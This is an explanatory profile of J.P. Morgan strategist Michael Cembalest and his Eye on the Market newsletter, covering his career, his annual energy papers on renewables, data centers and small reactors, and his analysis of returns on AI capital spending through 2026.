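# Michael Cembalest: J.P. Morgan strategist and author of Eye on the Market

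## Career at J.P. Morgan and the start of Eye on the Market

Michael Cembalest joined J.P. Morgan in 1987 and is chairman of market and investment strategy for J.P. Morgan Asset & Wealth Management, which invests money for pension funds, fund buyers and wealthy families. The division managed $4 trillion for clients in January 2025, according to his J.P. Morgan staff biography, *Michael Cembalest*. Outside the bank, he is best known for Eye on the Market, a newsletter he has written for J.P. Morgan clients and the public since 2005. It now has a companion podcast.

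Investors read *Eye on the Market* partly for Cembalest's position at J.P. Morgan and partly for how he writes. J.P. Morgan's page for the publication lists politics, energy and municipal finance as subjects alongside markets and economics. Cembalest also publicly challenges other forecasters. In November 2019 he took about 15 well-known forecasters of doom and charted what would have happened to an investor who bought bonds and bet against stocks in the week of each warning. The issue's title described the doomsayers as expensive to listen to. Cembalest (2025) recalled with some satisfaction that the chart upset a lot of people.

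### From corporate finance to chief strategist

Cembalest earned a B.A. from Tufts University in 1984 and an M.A. from Columbia's School of International and Public Affairs in 1986. An earlier edition of his J.P. Morgan staff biography, *Michael Cembalest*, which gives asset figures from 2019, lists his posts at the bank in order. He started in corporate finance, which helps companies raise money, and then became head strategist for emerging markets fixed income at J.P. Morgan Securities. A strategist in that role studies the bonds of governments and companies in developing countries and advises the bank's trading clients on them, but doesn't manage the money.

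He then moved to the investing side, heading a fixed income division of the bank's investment management business. He was responsible for high grade bonds (from borrowers with strong credit ratings), high yield bonds (from weaker borrowers, who pay more interest), emerging market bonds, and municipal bonds (issued by American states and cities). He then spent eight years as chief investment officer of the Global Private Bank, which serves rich individuals and families. In that role he was responsible for how client portfolios were divided among stocks, bonds and other assets.

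J.P. Morgan says Cembalest joined in 1987 but gives no year for any of his later posts. The best available date for his present job comes from the Capital Allocators podcast. *Eye on the Market*, its summary of a long interview with him, puts the start in 2012, after his eight years at the private bank, so he would have become chief investment officer there in about 2004. He held three jobs between 1987 and 2004, with no public dates for the moves between them. The same summary mentions that he watched one financial crisis unfold in the late 1980s and avoided another in the late 1990s. The second could have been the Asian and Russian debt crises, which would fit a job in emerging market bonds, but this is a guess.

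Cembalest's official biographies differ. The one published with *The Icarus Files*, his issue on the chipmaker Nvidia, omits his work in corporate finance and the fixed income division, and goes straight from emerging market strategy to the private bank. An older edition lists him as a member of the investment committee for J.P. Morgan's own retirement plan, but by 2025 the bank described that membership as past. He remains on the investment committee of Asset & Wealth Management, and since 2012 he has mainly led the market and investment views that the division gives its institutional, fund and private banking clients.

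Cembalest gives his own version of how he got there in a short autobiography, "Just So Stories". Its turning points are a small piece of candy and a dinner party he was not invited to.

### From On My Mind to a rapid-fire letter

Eye on the Market replaced On My Mind, a client letter that Cembalest wrote every six months before 2005. In a July 2025 J.P. Morgan video, he said the collapse of the dot-com boom had convinced him that writing twice a year was no longer enough and that clients needed a "rapid-fire approach". He gave a later example, the 2023 failure of Silicon Valley Bank, which played out over a few days.

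If the arithmetic above is right, Cembalest had been chief investment officer for about a year when he launched Eye on the Market. He says its purpose was to tell clients what the bank's investors were thinking and how they were managing the clients' money. He was in charge of the portfolios for about the first seven years of the newsletter, and has written it as a strategist since 2012.

Cembalest chooses topics by asking what is driving markets, and some take months of work. When the second Trump administration raised tariffs in 2025, he and his team built a model to calculate how far each policy would raise the average tariff rate in practice, because he did not want to rely on other people's estimates of the effect. The model covered all 12,000 product codes in the census trade data and about 200 trading partners, and it accounted for exemptions.

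J.P. Morgan already had money at stake in municipal bonds when Cembalest began writing about municipal pensions. He roughly estimates that the bank manages $80 billion to $100 billion of these bonds for clients, who hold them as a safe investment. A city's ability to repay depends on the pensions and health care it has promised retired workers as well as its general obligation debt, the bonds it backs with its power to tax. If the city has not set aside enough for those promises, the shortfall is a claim on the same taxes, so two cities with identical bond debt can be very different risks. Cembalest says he has never seen an outside firm add up the full obligations, so every couple of years his team goes through hundreds of pension reports, including those of plans that several employers share, and calculates a total for the important states, cities and counties.

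In the May 2018 podcast episode "The Arc and the Covenants", Cembalest (2018) discussed one round of this work. He ranked governments on a debt ratio he devised that includes these obligations. He also made the legal point that bondholders should care about the obligations because, in past cases, bondholders had lost more than pensioners. He thought municipalities still had time to repair the gaps, though some faced hard choices. In August 2011, he had used the same kind of analysis to dispute a 60 Minutes broadcast in which the analyst Meredith Whitney warned of a wave of municipal trouble.

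Cembalest produces *Eye on the Market* with three analysts at any one time. He estimates that he reads about 2,000 pages of research a week, and he follows up by calling the people who wrote it. Most of the expertise he describes comes from outside the bank. He says he can call almost anyone, introduce himself as the chief strategist at J.P. Morgan, and get help, which he credits to the reputation that Jamie Dimon, the bank's chief executive, has given the firm. The energy scientist Vaclav Smil served for eleven years as technical adviser on the annual energy papers, the project of which Cembalest is proudest. Colleagues also contribute. The investment chief of the bank's infrastructure group was a guest on a 2018 episode about energy, and *Semiquincententacles* (Cembalest, 2026), published in June 2026, includes an analysis of China's money supply credited to a colleague, Alex Wolf.

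Cembalest says that the bank has blocked only two pieces over their content, while publishing some 4,500 pages, and he thanks Dimon for supporting a letter that "names names". The count is his own, from a video that the bank produced to celebrate him, and it doesn't include anything he decided not to write. Still, the published issues do cover contentious subjects. The June 2026 issue has a long section on the growing unpredictability of the rule of law in the United States and another on the federal government's defunding of science, which few banks would choose to publish under their own name.

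### Charts, puns and the calendar

A typical issue has many charts with short, opinionated text between them. *Rear Window*, the September 1, 2026 issue, has about thirty charts in ten pages, and another two pages of legal text. Nearly all the charts have their data source and date underneath. In the issue, Cembalest (2026) reviewed a year of his market calls, questioned New York City's housing policy and reported that he had landed a 200-pound tarpon from a kayak in Trinidad.

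The title, like many of the others, comes from a film. Recent examples include "The Blob", "Home Alone" and "Salem's Lot". Other titles come from books, including "The Winter of our Discontent" and "Future Shock". The joke in the title often conveys the issue's argument. "Home Alone" compared Kevin Warsh, the new chair of the Federal Reserve, with Kevin McCallister, the boy who must defend the house until the adults return. A 2021 warning about SPACs, shell companies that raise money on the stock market and then look for a business to buy, was titled "Hydraulic Spacking".

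The charts can be as odd as the titles. In April 2010, to show how badly matched the members of the euro were, Cembalest compared them with arbitrary groups of countries and found that even those whose names begin with M were more alike. He illustrated the point with Lego figures. A plainer chart, from April 2014, showed that in recoveries from recession, stocks almost always turned up before payrolls, industrial production and loan delinquencies improved. His favorite example is the financial crisis, when bank shares reached their low in early 2009, after only 8% of the eventual bank failures.

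Every January 1, Cembalest publishes the Outlook, a long issue on his view of the year ahead. In *Eye on the Market Outlook 2026*, titled "Smothering Heights", he asked whether the dominance of the big AI companies could last (Cembalest, 2026). His annual energy paper follows in March or April, and he has answered client questions in July issues. He reviews private equity and other alternative investments every second year.

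In July 2025 he also published the 20th anniversary edition, for which he selected 30 pieces out of 584, an average of about 29 issues a year. It came out as a website, a PDF and a small run of bound books, with extra sections on politics, medicine and his own life. The podcast list suggests a slower pace now, with ten episodes between early March and early November 2026, roughly one a month, each 18 to 39 minutes long. But the list undercounts his writing, as it has no episode for the mid-year energy update he published over the summer (Cembalest, 2026).

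The thirty pieces are a good introduction to the range of Cembalest's work. But he picked them himself, and he remembers the ones that proved right, such as his November 2006 warning about subprime mortgages, so they are a poor sample of his judgment.

The oldest episode on the podcast list dates from January 29, 2018. By that summer, Cembalest was recording one or two episodes most months, usually to discuss a new issue of the newsletter, and some included video to show the charts. The newsletter's official page now also links to his LinkedIn account. *Rear Window* also links to Instagram posts of the tarpon.

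### Interviews

Cembalest has a reputation for refusing interviews. In July 2023 the wealth manager Josh Brown wrote on his blog, The Reformed Broker, that Cembalest "doesn't do media", meaning no television, no radio and no interviews with the *Wall Street Journal*. Brown was announcing that Cembalest had just come on his podcast, and he used the rarity of such appearances to promote the episode. Cembalest has not published a policy of refusing interviews.

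Cembalest also gives long interviews. In 2018 he spoke with the investor Ted Seides on Capital Allocators about his early career, his evaluation of Bernie Madoff and what he calls the chart that everyone hates, which shows how entitlement spending crowds out the rest of the federal budget. He appeared on Brown's show, The Compound and Friends, in the 2023 episode *Michael Cembalest Takes Us to School*, and again for the newsletter's twentieth anniversary. On a 2025 podcast, Scott Galloway argued that investors were about to abandon American assets. Cembalest disagreed, and a year later he published charts to argue that he had been right. He also speaks to institutions, and CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, has his biography on file as a presenter.

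### Whose view it is

Each issue of Eye on the Market carries a disclaimer that the views are Cembalest's own judgment, that they may differ from those of other parts of JPMorgan Chase, and that the material "in no way constitutes J.P. Morgan Research". The last phrase refers to J.P. Morgan Global Research, a department on the investment banking and trading side of the firm that has its own economists, strategists and forecasts. Cembalest works in the arm that manages clients' money.

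Even friendly hosts describe Cembalest's role imprecisely. Brown's blog introduced him as head of research for asset and wealth management, while the anniversary episode of The Compound and Friends, *Trump Is Winning His Trade War*, credited him with running research at the bank for twenty years.

Someone who knows Cembalest but no other J.P. Morgan strategist might well credit him with forecasts from the bank's Global Research department. In June 2026, for example, Estrada (2026), in *What bubble?*, reported for *Fortune* that "JPMorgan says" the AI spending boom is profitable for now. The bank had raised its estimate of worldwide capital spending on AI (the money that goes into long-lived assets such as data centers and chips) through 2030 from $5.1 trillion to $5.5 trillion. It expected the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centers, to spend $650 billion in 2026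 and more than $1.1 trillion in 2027. Estrada credited these figures to Global Research's midyear outlook. The speakers in the accompanying podcast, J.P. Morgan's *2026 mid-year outlook* (2026), are Bruce Kasman, Jay Barry, Mislav Matejka and other members of that department.

Cembalest had published his own views in *Semiquincententacles* two days before the *Fortune* story. He was positive about American companies and showed that they were more profitable than companies elsewhere. But he also saw signs of "investor exuberance in AI" and devoted a section to the danger of having "all the AI eggs in one basket". The two documents differ enough in emphasis that quoting one would misrepresent the views of the other's author.

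A third J.P. Morgan view that season came from J.P. Morgan Wealth Management, which despite its name is not part of Cembalest's Asset & Wealth Management arm. Its midyear outlook for clients, *Promise and Pressure* (2026), suggested that the AI "supercycle" may only be getting started. It advised clients to avoid vulnerable legacy software companies, whereas Cembalest had argued in March that panicked investors had sold the sector too far. The outlook does draw on Eye on the Market for oil and Taiwan, citing it in footnotes under Cembalest's name, as it cites the International Energy Agency.

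## The annual energy papers

Cembalest has published a paper on energy every year since about 2011. In the sixteenth, *Fighting Words* (Cembalest, 2026), dated March 3, 2026, he examines the disputes between supporters of renewables, fossil fuels and nuclear power. The cover shows the three camps pointing weapons at one another in a scene modeled on the shootout in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*. J.P. Morgan lists earlier titles such as "Many Rivers to Cross" (2017) and "Pascal's Wager" (2018).

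In *Michael Cembalest Does the Math on the Energy Transition*, an episode of the podcast Columbia Energy Exchange, Cembalest told Jason Bordoff of Columbia University that the series began with his clients. They knew their own industries well but understood almost nothing about energy, and he said he didn't know much more himself. People in Silicon Valley told him the country should shut every coal plant tomorrow to signal the market to find a replacement. He decided to leave most long-range forecasting to the agencies that already do it and to write what he calls a forensic analysis of the present.

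The 2026 paper has 96 pages and, by Cembalest's count, about 200 charts, and he tells readers to pick the chapters they want. Vaclav Smil is no longer its adviser, but it includes four pages of charts from his latest work. In *Heliocentrism*, the previous year's paper, Cembalest (2025) also thanked Paul Joskow of MIT and specialists in hydrogen, nuclear power and superconductors. People who aren't clients of the bank read the papers too. Bordoff calls the paper a must-read, and a party to a case before California's utility regulator filed the 2025 edition as an exhibit.

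### The straight line

The central argument is clearest in the 2025 paper. The world had spent about $9 trillion on wind, solar, electric vehicles, storage, electrified heat and power grids, but the renewable share of final energy (the energy delivered to homes, vehicles and factories) was still rising slowly and linearly. Cembalest put the pace since 2010 at 0.6% a year in Europe, 0.4% in China and 0.3% in the United States. The cover describes the $9 trillion as a decade's spending, but inside he counts from 2010, which is closer to fifteen years.

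Those figures must be percentage points. He wrote that Europe would need about 20 years to reach 30%, and a gain of 0.6 points a year would lift its share from about 18% to 30% in that time. If the share grew by 0.6% of itself each year, it would still be near 20% after 20 years. At the 2025 pace, the share would rise over ten years by 6 points in Europe, 4 in China and 3 in the United States.

He chose this measure because it takes everything into account. Solar made up about 60% of the world's new generating capacity in 2024, but it supplied only about 7% of electricity and 2% of final energy. Panels produce nothing at night, and most transport, heating and industry doesn't run on electricity. Electric car sales can mislead in the same way, because cars now last much longer, so the fleet changes slowly.

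He explains the slow pace by arguing that fast industrial transitions pay for themselves. Steelmakers abandoned open hearth furnaces within about 20 years because the replacements cut production time by more than 90% and energy use by 80% to 90%. Most renewable technologies cut emissions without giving the buyer a comparable gain, so governments have to subsidize them where carbon has no serious price. Heat pumps illustrate the problem. Cembalest replaced his home's oil furnace with one and now needs a third of the energy, but electricity typically costs about three times as much as natural gas per unit of energy, which would cancel the saving for a household switching from gas.

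He also has a long-running quarrel with Mark Jacobson of Stanford, who reported that wind, water and solar power exceeded California's demand on 98 of 116 days in the spring of 2024. Cembalest objected that Jacobson counted any day when this happened for as little as five minutes. He did his own count by the hour and found that renewables and batteries met at least three-quarters of California's demand in 26% of hours in 2024. Both figures can be true, but the hourly one is far more useful for deciding whether the state still needs gas plants.

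The $9 trillion is weaker evidence than the chart because it is total spending. People would have bought cars, power plants and transmission lines anyway, so the figure doesn't measure how much extra the transition cost.

The renewable share has also begun to rise faster. In the Columbia interview, Cembalest said it was rising by about 1 point a year in Europe and China and half that in the United States, and he thought 1.25 to 1.5 points was possible within a couple of years. In the 2026 paper, he calculates that if renewables and total energy use keep growing at their average rates for 2020 to 2024, Europe's renewable share will rise from 20% in 2025 to 40% in 2035, while China's will reach 30% and the United States' 20%. Europe's increase would average 2 points a year, more than three times the pace he reported in 2025.

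Europe would gain 6, 10 or 20 points in a decade, depending on which of Cembalest's figures one extends. The 20-point gain comes from compounding growth rates, which makes the line curve upward. "Mostly linear" fairly describes the chart since 2010, but it is a much less reliable guide to the next ten years, and his own projection is a good reason to doubt that the trend will stay linear.

### Primary and final energy

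Some critics accuse people who argue that the energy transition will be slow of a "primary energy fallacy". Primary energy is energy as first extracted or captured, including whatever later escapes as waste heat. A gas plant that is 40% efficient burns 2.5 units of fuel for each unit of electricity. A wind turbine that replaces it burns no fuel and needs to supply only the 1 unit of electricity. Assuming that renewables must replace all 2.5 units makes the job look 2.5 times as big as it is. The error is larger for gasoline cars, which turn only about 18% of their fuel's energy into motion, compared with 80% to 90% for an electric motor.

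Cembalest accepts the point and built a measure called "useful final energy" to address it. He starts with the oil, gas and coal that each country uses for transport, electricity and heat, and subtracts the waste heat, which he estimates from the typical efficiencies of the engines, power plants and furnaces now in service. He then subtracts the energy used to extract, refine and distribute fuel, move electricity through the grid, and run nuclear plants. On this measure the United States used 45 exajoules in 2024, compared with 95 exajoules of primary energy.

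Cembalest's adjustment hardly changes the fossil share, because most published statistics already contain a rough correction. Suppose a country gets 1 unit of electricity from wind and 1 from gas, and the gas plants burn 2.5 units of fuel to produce it. Counting that fuel against 1 unit of wind power would make the system 71% fossil. Statisticians usually scale the wind up to 2.5, as though it too had come from a 40% efficient plant, which makes the fossil share 50%. Cembalest scales the gas down to 1 instead, which also gives 50%. He finds that decarbonization runs at roughly the same speed either way, so the fallacy doesn't explain his straight line.

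His measure works well for power plants and engines but less well for heat pumps, which draw warmth from the air or ground and can deliver 3 units of heat from 1 unit of electricity. Suppose two houses each need 3 units of heat, and one has a gas furnace while the other has a heat pump running on wind power. The furnace uses 3 units of gas and the heat pump uses 1 unit of electricity, so renewables heat half the houses but count for only 25% of the energy. Cembalest describes this in an appendix and defends it by saying he wants to measure the energy people buy, since that is what a country has to produce or import. This is reasonable for planning supply, but the measure will increasingly understate the progress of the transition as heat pumps spread. The distortion is probably small for now, since by Smil's figures only about 12% of European households have a heat pump.

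### Data centers and power prices

The longest chapter of the 2026 paper is about data centers, and Cembalest starts with the evidence in their favor. Adjusted for inflation, the average American power price rose only from 13 to 15 cents per kilowatt-hour after 2022. Utilities have spent heavily on protecting the grid from fires and storms, an expense that has little to do with AI. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that, between 2019 and 2024, prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew faster.

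But data centers were a smaller factor for part of that period, and a national average doesn't show what happens near them. The best evidence comes from PJM, the grid operator for a region that includes Virginia, Pennsylvania, Maryland and Ohio. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants to commit to being available at peak demand, and the cost of these commitments rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in a year. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the new total to data centers, about three-quarters of the increase. In Maryland, the auction raised customers' bills by 2% to 24%, depending on the utility.

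Two other studies also link data centers to higher wholesale prices. Bloomberg compared prices at 25,000 points on the grid and found that the places where prices had risen since 2020 were a median of 23 miles from major data center activity, compared with 79 miles for places where prices had fallen. That could partly reflect where developers choose to build. Economists led by Jamal Mamkhezri used a better design, looking at Virginia before and after new data centers connected, and estimated a 7.3% increase in local wholesale prices. Cembalest calls his evidence circumstantial and limits his claim to some locations, which seems right.

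Who should pay is now a political fight. Local opposition helped stop at least 25 American data center projects in 2025, four times as many as the year before. Several states are raising rates for the largest users, though the consultancy Wood Mackenzie found that even special data center rates may not cover the cost of new power plants. Cembalest expects the big companies to pay if they must, because power is only 10% to 15% of a data center's lifetime cost and a delay can cost far more.

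Getting the power at all may be harder. The Texas grid operator projects 200 gigawatts of requests from large new users, up from 56 in 2024, with about 70% coming from data centers. Developers file many requests for projects they never build, so the total overstates real demand, but supply is still tight. Cembalest (2025), in *Q&A from the Eye on the Market client mailbag*, reported waits of three to seven years for the turbines in the most efficient gas plants, whose cost had doubled in two years to $2,500 per kilowatt. New solar and wind add less than their rated capacity. In the podcast version of the 2026 paper, J.P. Morgan's *Fighting Words* (2026), he said that the 65 gigawatts the country added the previous year shrink to about 25 after adjustment for what each source can supply when the grid is short.

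One proposed solution is for data centers to cut their power use at peak times. Camus Energy and a Princeton laboratory argue that flexible connections, combined with on-site power, would let data centers open years sooner without harming other customers. Cembalest isn't persuaded, partly because Google paid for the research, which is a reason for caution but doesn't show that the analysis is wrong. His better objection, in a footnote, is that most data center work consists of cloud services and answering users' AI requests around the clock, which operators can't easily pause. PJM's monitor adds that the grid operator has no authority to enforce the cuts.

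Cembalest still doubts the highest forecasts of electricity demand. In 2007 the US Energy Information Administration projected demand of 5,200 terawatt-hours by 2023, and he notes that actual demand was about 4,500 because appliances and computers became more efficient. By the time of the Columbia interview, he expected data centers to use less power than consultants had forecast, and thought some of the new power equipment might prove surplus.

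### Solar power around the clock

In his most detailed calculation, Cembalest rebuts an analysis by the energy think tank Ember. Ember reported in June 2025 that solar panels and batteries could supply a constant 1 gigawatt in Las Vegas for 97% of the hours in a year, at $104 per megawatt-hour, 38% more than gas. Cembalest published a first response that July and the full version in 2026.

Cembalest first ran Ember's assumptions through his hourly model. He got $108, including a gas plant to cover the 10% of demand that the solar power system in his model didn't meet. So he and Ember agree on the arithmetic but disagree about the assumptions.

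| Input | Ember | Cembalest |
|---|---|---|
| Solar, per kilowatt | $436 | $923 plus 21% indirect costs |
| Batteries, per kilowatt-hour | $165 | $228 |
| Gas plant, per kilowatt | $1,400 (inferred) | $2,500 plus 21% indirect costs |
| Demand | Constant | Varies by hour and season |
| Cost of the solar-heavy system, per megawatt-hour | $104 | About $210 |

The solar price matters most, because Cembalest's figure adds about $4 billion for the 6 gigawatts of panels in the design, while his battery price adds about $1 billion. Ember used a global average dominated by Chinese projects, and an American developer can't buy at that price, so his argument is stronger for Las Vegas. Even with a 40% tax credit, solar and storage remained more expensive than gas.

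The comparison may come out differently outside the US. Cembalest calculates that the two systems would cost about the same if gas rose from $3.50 to $8 per million British thermal units, solar fell to $335 per kilowatt and batteries fell to $68 per kilowatt-hour. He calls those prices a long way off, "at least in the US". But $335 is not far below the global average of $436, and many countries already pay more than $8 for gas. In the Columbia interview, he himself said that the comparison is different in Pakistan and Europe.

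His spoken estimates vary more, even for what sounds like much the same comparison. In the podcast he said solar, batteries and backup gas for a data center would cost two to two and a half times as much as a gas turbine, while in the Columbia interview he said solar and storage cost 50% more than an efficient gas plant. He grants that solar and batteries are quicker to install, which could justify the premium for a company losing revenue while it waits for a turbine.

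### The price of small reactors

Small modular reactors (SMRs) have a capacity of under 300 megawatts, and developers hope to build them largely from factory-made parts. Cembalest accepts that engineers can build them but asks whether they can produce electricity for $125 to $130 per megawatt-hour, counting construction and financing over the plant's life. That target is already lenient, since he puts a new gas plant at $55 to $85.

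His main estimate uses figures from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility that has studied building one. With a construction cost of $18,000 per kilowatt, a 60-year life, output at 95% of capacity and a 7.7% discount rate, the first plant would produce power at $196. A 30% fall in construction costs would bring that to about $150. Construction accounts for roughly $168 of the $196, so construction costs would have to fall by about 40% to reach $130. Allison Macfarlane, a former chair of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and a co-author estimated $200 to $400 for most of the designs they reviewed.

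Cembalest also thinks history counts against small reactors. Utilities began with small plants in the 1950s and moved to about 1,000 megawatts by 1980, because so much of a plant's cost is fixed regardless of size. SMR developers want to return to smaller plants and make up for the lost economies of scale through mass production. China builds large reactors far more cheaply than Western countries do, but its state nuclear company conceded in 2021 that power from its second small reactor would probably cost 50% more than power from its large ones.

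None of this is proof, because the American figures are estimates for plants that nobody has finished, and the TVA says its number is above the industry average. But the TVA's estimate is hard to dismiss, because the TVA is a possible buyer and has no reason to exaggerate the price.

### The Iran war and the cost of delay

The invasion of Iran began just before the 2026 paper came out, so Cembalest added a few pages on the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about 20% of the oil the world consumes. He used final energy to show that Spain is more exposed than its electricity mix suggests. Fossil fuels generate only 20% of its electricity but supply 70% of its total energy, and it imports all of them. He expected temporary price spikes to do only modest damage to economic growth, since many countries now use half as much oil per unit of output as in 1990.

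He returned to the subject in a special issue, J.P. Morgan's *Pandora's Bog* (2026), after attacks on Gulf energy infrastructure escalated. By the time of the Columbia interview he sounded more worried. He said oil stocks would reach "pretty dire levels" in about a month if countries kept drawing them down at the same rate, and that American gasoline, diesel and jet fuel prices had risen by around 40% even though the country exports more energy than it imports. When Bordoff asked whether the crisis changed his view of where energy was headed, he talked about oil's shrinking role in the economy and did not revise his estimate of the transition's pace.

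In the same interview, Cembalest brought up a criticism he considers fair. Some readers accept his facts and charts but complain that he prices the transition in detail and hardly tries to price the damage from a slow one. He charts ocean heat and acidification but doesn't estimate their cost to compare with the $9 trillion. He has asked a client to help find people who have studied the question, and plans to give one of them a guest section in the 2027 paper.

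## How AI entered his writing, from 2023 to 2026

Cembalest seems to have first written at length about large language models, the systems behind chatbots, in February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT came out. He had just heard Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, speak at a J.P. Morgan conference in Miami. In *Winter Heating* (Cembalest, 2023), he called the models "conventional wisdom" machines because they draw only on what people have already written down. He meant this partly as a compliment, since millions of people work in industries that package and sell conventional wisdom. He thought the models would raise productivity far more than crypto, hydrogen or the metaverse, which he had spent two years criticizing.

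He also listed many of the models' mistakes, including invented books, bibliographies and earnings figures. Meta withdrew its science model, Galactica, after three days, during which it produced articles about the history of bears in space. His most useful figures were on what AI answers could cost Google. He put the cost of a ChatGPT answer at roughly 2 cents, against 0.2 to 0.3 cents for an ordinary search. Citing Morgan Stanley, he wrote that Google's operating margin, then about 24%, would fall by 1.5 to 1.7 percentage points for every 10% of searches Google answered with AI. He added that Google planned to use a lighter model, so the real cost could be much lower.

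By September 2023, a fund of AI stocks had risen about 60% for the year while the rest of the market had risen about 5%. In *What was I made for*, Cembalest tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on 71 questions that he and his analysts had already answered for the newsletter. He let the model browse the web and read data files, then graded its speed, accuracy and depth against his team's work.

GPT-4 earned 26 As and 25 A-minuses, but also 13 Ds and 6 Fs. It invented numbers and refused to give a source, misread files, and included subtotals when it summed a column. Cembalest put its average at about 2.5 on the four-point American scale, though the grades he read out average about 3.0 and account for only 70 questions. The spread mattered more to him than the average. He couldn't tell in advance which answers were wrong, so he would have to check them all, and he asked how much time the tool would then save.

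That objection was sound for a model that failed more than a quarter of the questions, but it weakens as errors become rarer. In the 2026 Outlook, he cited an OpenAI study in which experts let AI try a task first and then fixed its mistakes. They worked about 1.5 times as fast, even with the checking. He said he was wary of AI companies' promotional material but found this study interesting.

His subject then shifted from what chatbots could do to what they meant for share prices. The podcast directory podm8 lists a September 2024 episode, "A severe case of COVIDIA", on the outlook for the AI-driven US stock market. The 2025 Outlook, "The Alchemists", followed in January. In September 2025 he warned about the software company Oracle, whose stock had jumped after OpenAI promised it $60 billion a year. OpenAI didn't yet earn that much, and Oracle hadn't yet built the data centers.

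### The return on $1.3 trillion

In *Smothering Heights*, Cembalest (2026) named four threats to the AI companies' moat, the barriers that protect their profits from competitors. He called it the largest moat in market history. The United States might not generate enough power for the data centers. China could build its own advanced chips and the machines that make them, which he expected it to do eventually. China could also move against Taiwan, where TSMC manufactures the chips that Nvidia designs. The most immediate risk was that the hyperscalers would never earn enough on what they had spent.

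His headline statistic was that 42 companies linked to AI had produced 65% to 75% of the S&P 500's gains since ChatGPT's launch. On the cover he described these as gains in "earnings, profits and capital spending", but on the first page he replaced "earnings" with "returns". In his table, the companies contributed 78% of the price return, 66% of the growth in earnings, and 71% of the growth in capital spending and research, so the range fits earnings and spending but slightly understates returns.

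All of these are shares of the increase since November 2022, so they don't show the 42 companies' share of the index's total profits. The list also includes Apple, Tesla, Uber and eight power companies, which have large businesses apart from AI. The statistic therefore measures how much the index depended on these companies, but is a poor measure of how much profit AI itself produced. The index did depend on them, since the rest of the S&P 500 rose 26%, less than stocks in Europe, Japan or China.

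Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had spent $1.3 trillion on capital projects and research since late 2022, much of it on generative AI. Cembalest warned that if profits didn't follow, investors could face another "metaverse moment" like 2022, when the seven biggest technology stocks fell by half. The name refers to the virtual worlds on which Meta was then spending heavily. The comparison is loose, because fast-rising interest rates also hurt technology stocks generally that year.

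Cembalest asked for "commensurate profits" without setting a threshold. If we assume a 10% return for illustration, the four companies would have to earn an extra $130 billion a year in operating profit after tax on the whole $1.3 trillion, or $65 billion if only half the spending was for AI. Both figures are for profit after the cost of replacing worn-out chips. For comparison, Cembalest put OpenAI's yearly revenue at $10 billion to $20 billion, and Microsoft was the only hyperscaler he could find that disclosed its AI revenue separately.

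Surveys of AI's customers gave conflicting results. MIT researchers reported in July 2025 that 95% of organizations were getting no return on generative AI, while about three-quarters of the companies in a Wharton survey that October reported a positive return. Cembalest preferred to look at profits and share prices. Only the suppliers of chips, equipment and power had clearly beaten the market. Companies selling AI software, and companies that could use AI to save on labor, had done no better than the average S&P 500 stock.

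He also tested a common worry that hyperscalers overstate their profits by assuming their chips will last too long. They spread the cost of a chip over the years they expect to use it, so a longer expected life raises reported profit now. Since 2020, Google and Microsoft had lengthened that life from three years to six. Cembalest recalculated earnings using a three-year life for equipment bought since January 2023. Earnings per share fell by 6% to 7% at the big four hyperscalers and by 17% at Oracle. For the big four, at least, that drop is too small to determine whether the boom pays off.

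Their borrowing was newer. For its Hyperion data center in Louisiana, Meta used a special purpose vehicle, a separate legal entity that borrows to build something and often keeps the debt off the sponsor's balance sheet. Meta owns 20% of the vehicle and the investment firm Blue Owl owns 80%. The Blue Owl side borrowed $27 billion. Meta will rent the site on four-year renewable leases, and has guaranteed to compensate lenders if it leaves and the site then sells for too little to repay them.

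Cembalest ignored the legal form and added the debt back. By his count, Meta's net debt rose within a few months from about 7% to 63% of its yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, compared with about 200% for the median S&P 500 company. Meta could easily afford the debt, so he was concerned instead about the change in how the boom was being financed.

He also offered a calculation in support of the optimists. If 5 billion people each used 1.6 million tokens a day (a token is a small piece of text that a model reads or writes), serving them would take 23 to 92 gigawatts of computing capacity. The world had about 20 gigawatts suited to AI. He concluded that existing capacity might be enough for these consumers, with nothing left for businesses, but by his own figures it falls short of even the low estimate. The result also depends almost entirely on the assumption of 1.6 million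 tokens. In a footnote, he estimated that a person who asks 25 simple questions a day uses 12,500 tokens, less than a hundredth as many.

OpenAI, which had promised its partners $1.4 trillion, was counting on that much demand. Cembalest called the company arguably the biggest corporate risk to the AI story.

### The evidence by September 2026

In his September 2026 issue, Cembalest reported the hyperscalers' second-quarter results. Yearly revenue had grown 37% at Amazon's cloud business, 43% at Microsoft's and 82% at Google's. Amazon had $496 billion in signed contracts that it had yet to fulfill, and Google had $514 billion. He took these backlogs as more evidence that AI was making money.

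These figures are better evidence than the surveys, because customers have committed to pay. But the growth rates cover all cloud services, and the backlog's value depends on whether customers can pay. If much of it comes from AI companies that must raise the money first, as OpenAI must to pay Oracle, the hyperscalers still bear part of the original risk.

Profits were harder to interpret because Amazon, Google and Microsoft own stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI, and they book a profit when the estimated value of a stake rises. On the podcast, Cembalest said S&P 500 earnings had grown almost 50% in a year, or about 30% without such gains. The median company's earnings had grown 10% to 12%. A higher valuation for Anthropic brings in no money from customers, so the gains don't help answer his question about returns.

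He gave different figures for spending and debt in the written issue and on the podcast.

| Measure | Written issue | Podcast |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in 2024 | $460 billion, including research | About $200 billion of "AI capital spending" |
| Spending over the latest 12 months | $870 billion, including research | $750 billion |
| New debt in 2026 so far | About $320 billion | Almost $300 billion |
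| Long-term debt, relative to new long-term Treasury borrowing | 50% | Almost 70% |

Research budgets can't explain the gap in spending. If they did, hyperscaler research would have fallen from about $260 billion a year to $120 billion, which is hard to believe during an AI race. The written figures are safer because it is clear what they include. At the 10% return used above, one year of spending at $870 billion would add $87 billion to the yearly profit the companies need.

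Cembalest told podcast listeners that the 50% debt figure printed in the issue left out SPVs and that 70% included them. But the published chart, dated a day after the issue, includes SPVs, and its scale stops at 60%. He may have recorded the podcast from a draft and corrected the chart afterward, which would make 50% the better figure, but he hasn't explained the difference.

Even at 50%, the hyperscalers and Nvidia were competing with the government for buyers of long-term bonds, and Cembalest thought they might be helping to push up interest rates. That is more of a problem for the Treasury than for the companies. In the same issue, he put Meta's debt, including SPVs, at just 45% of its yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation.

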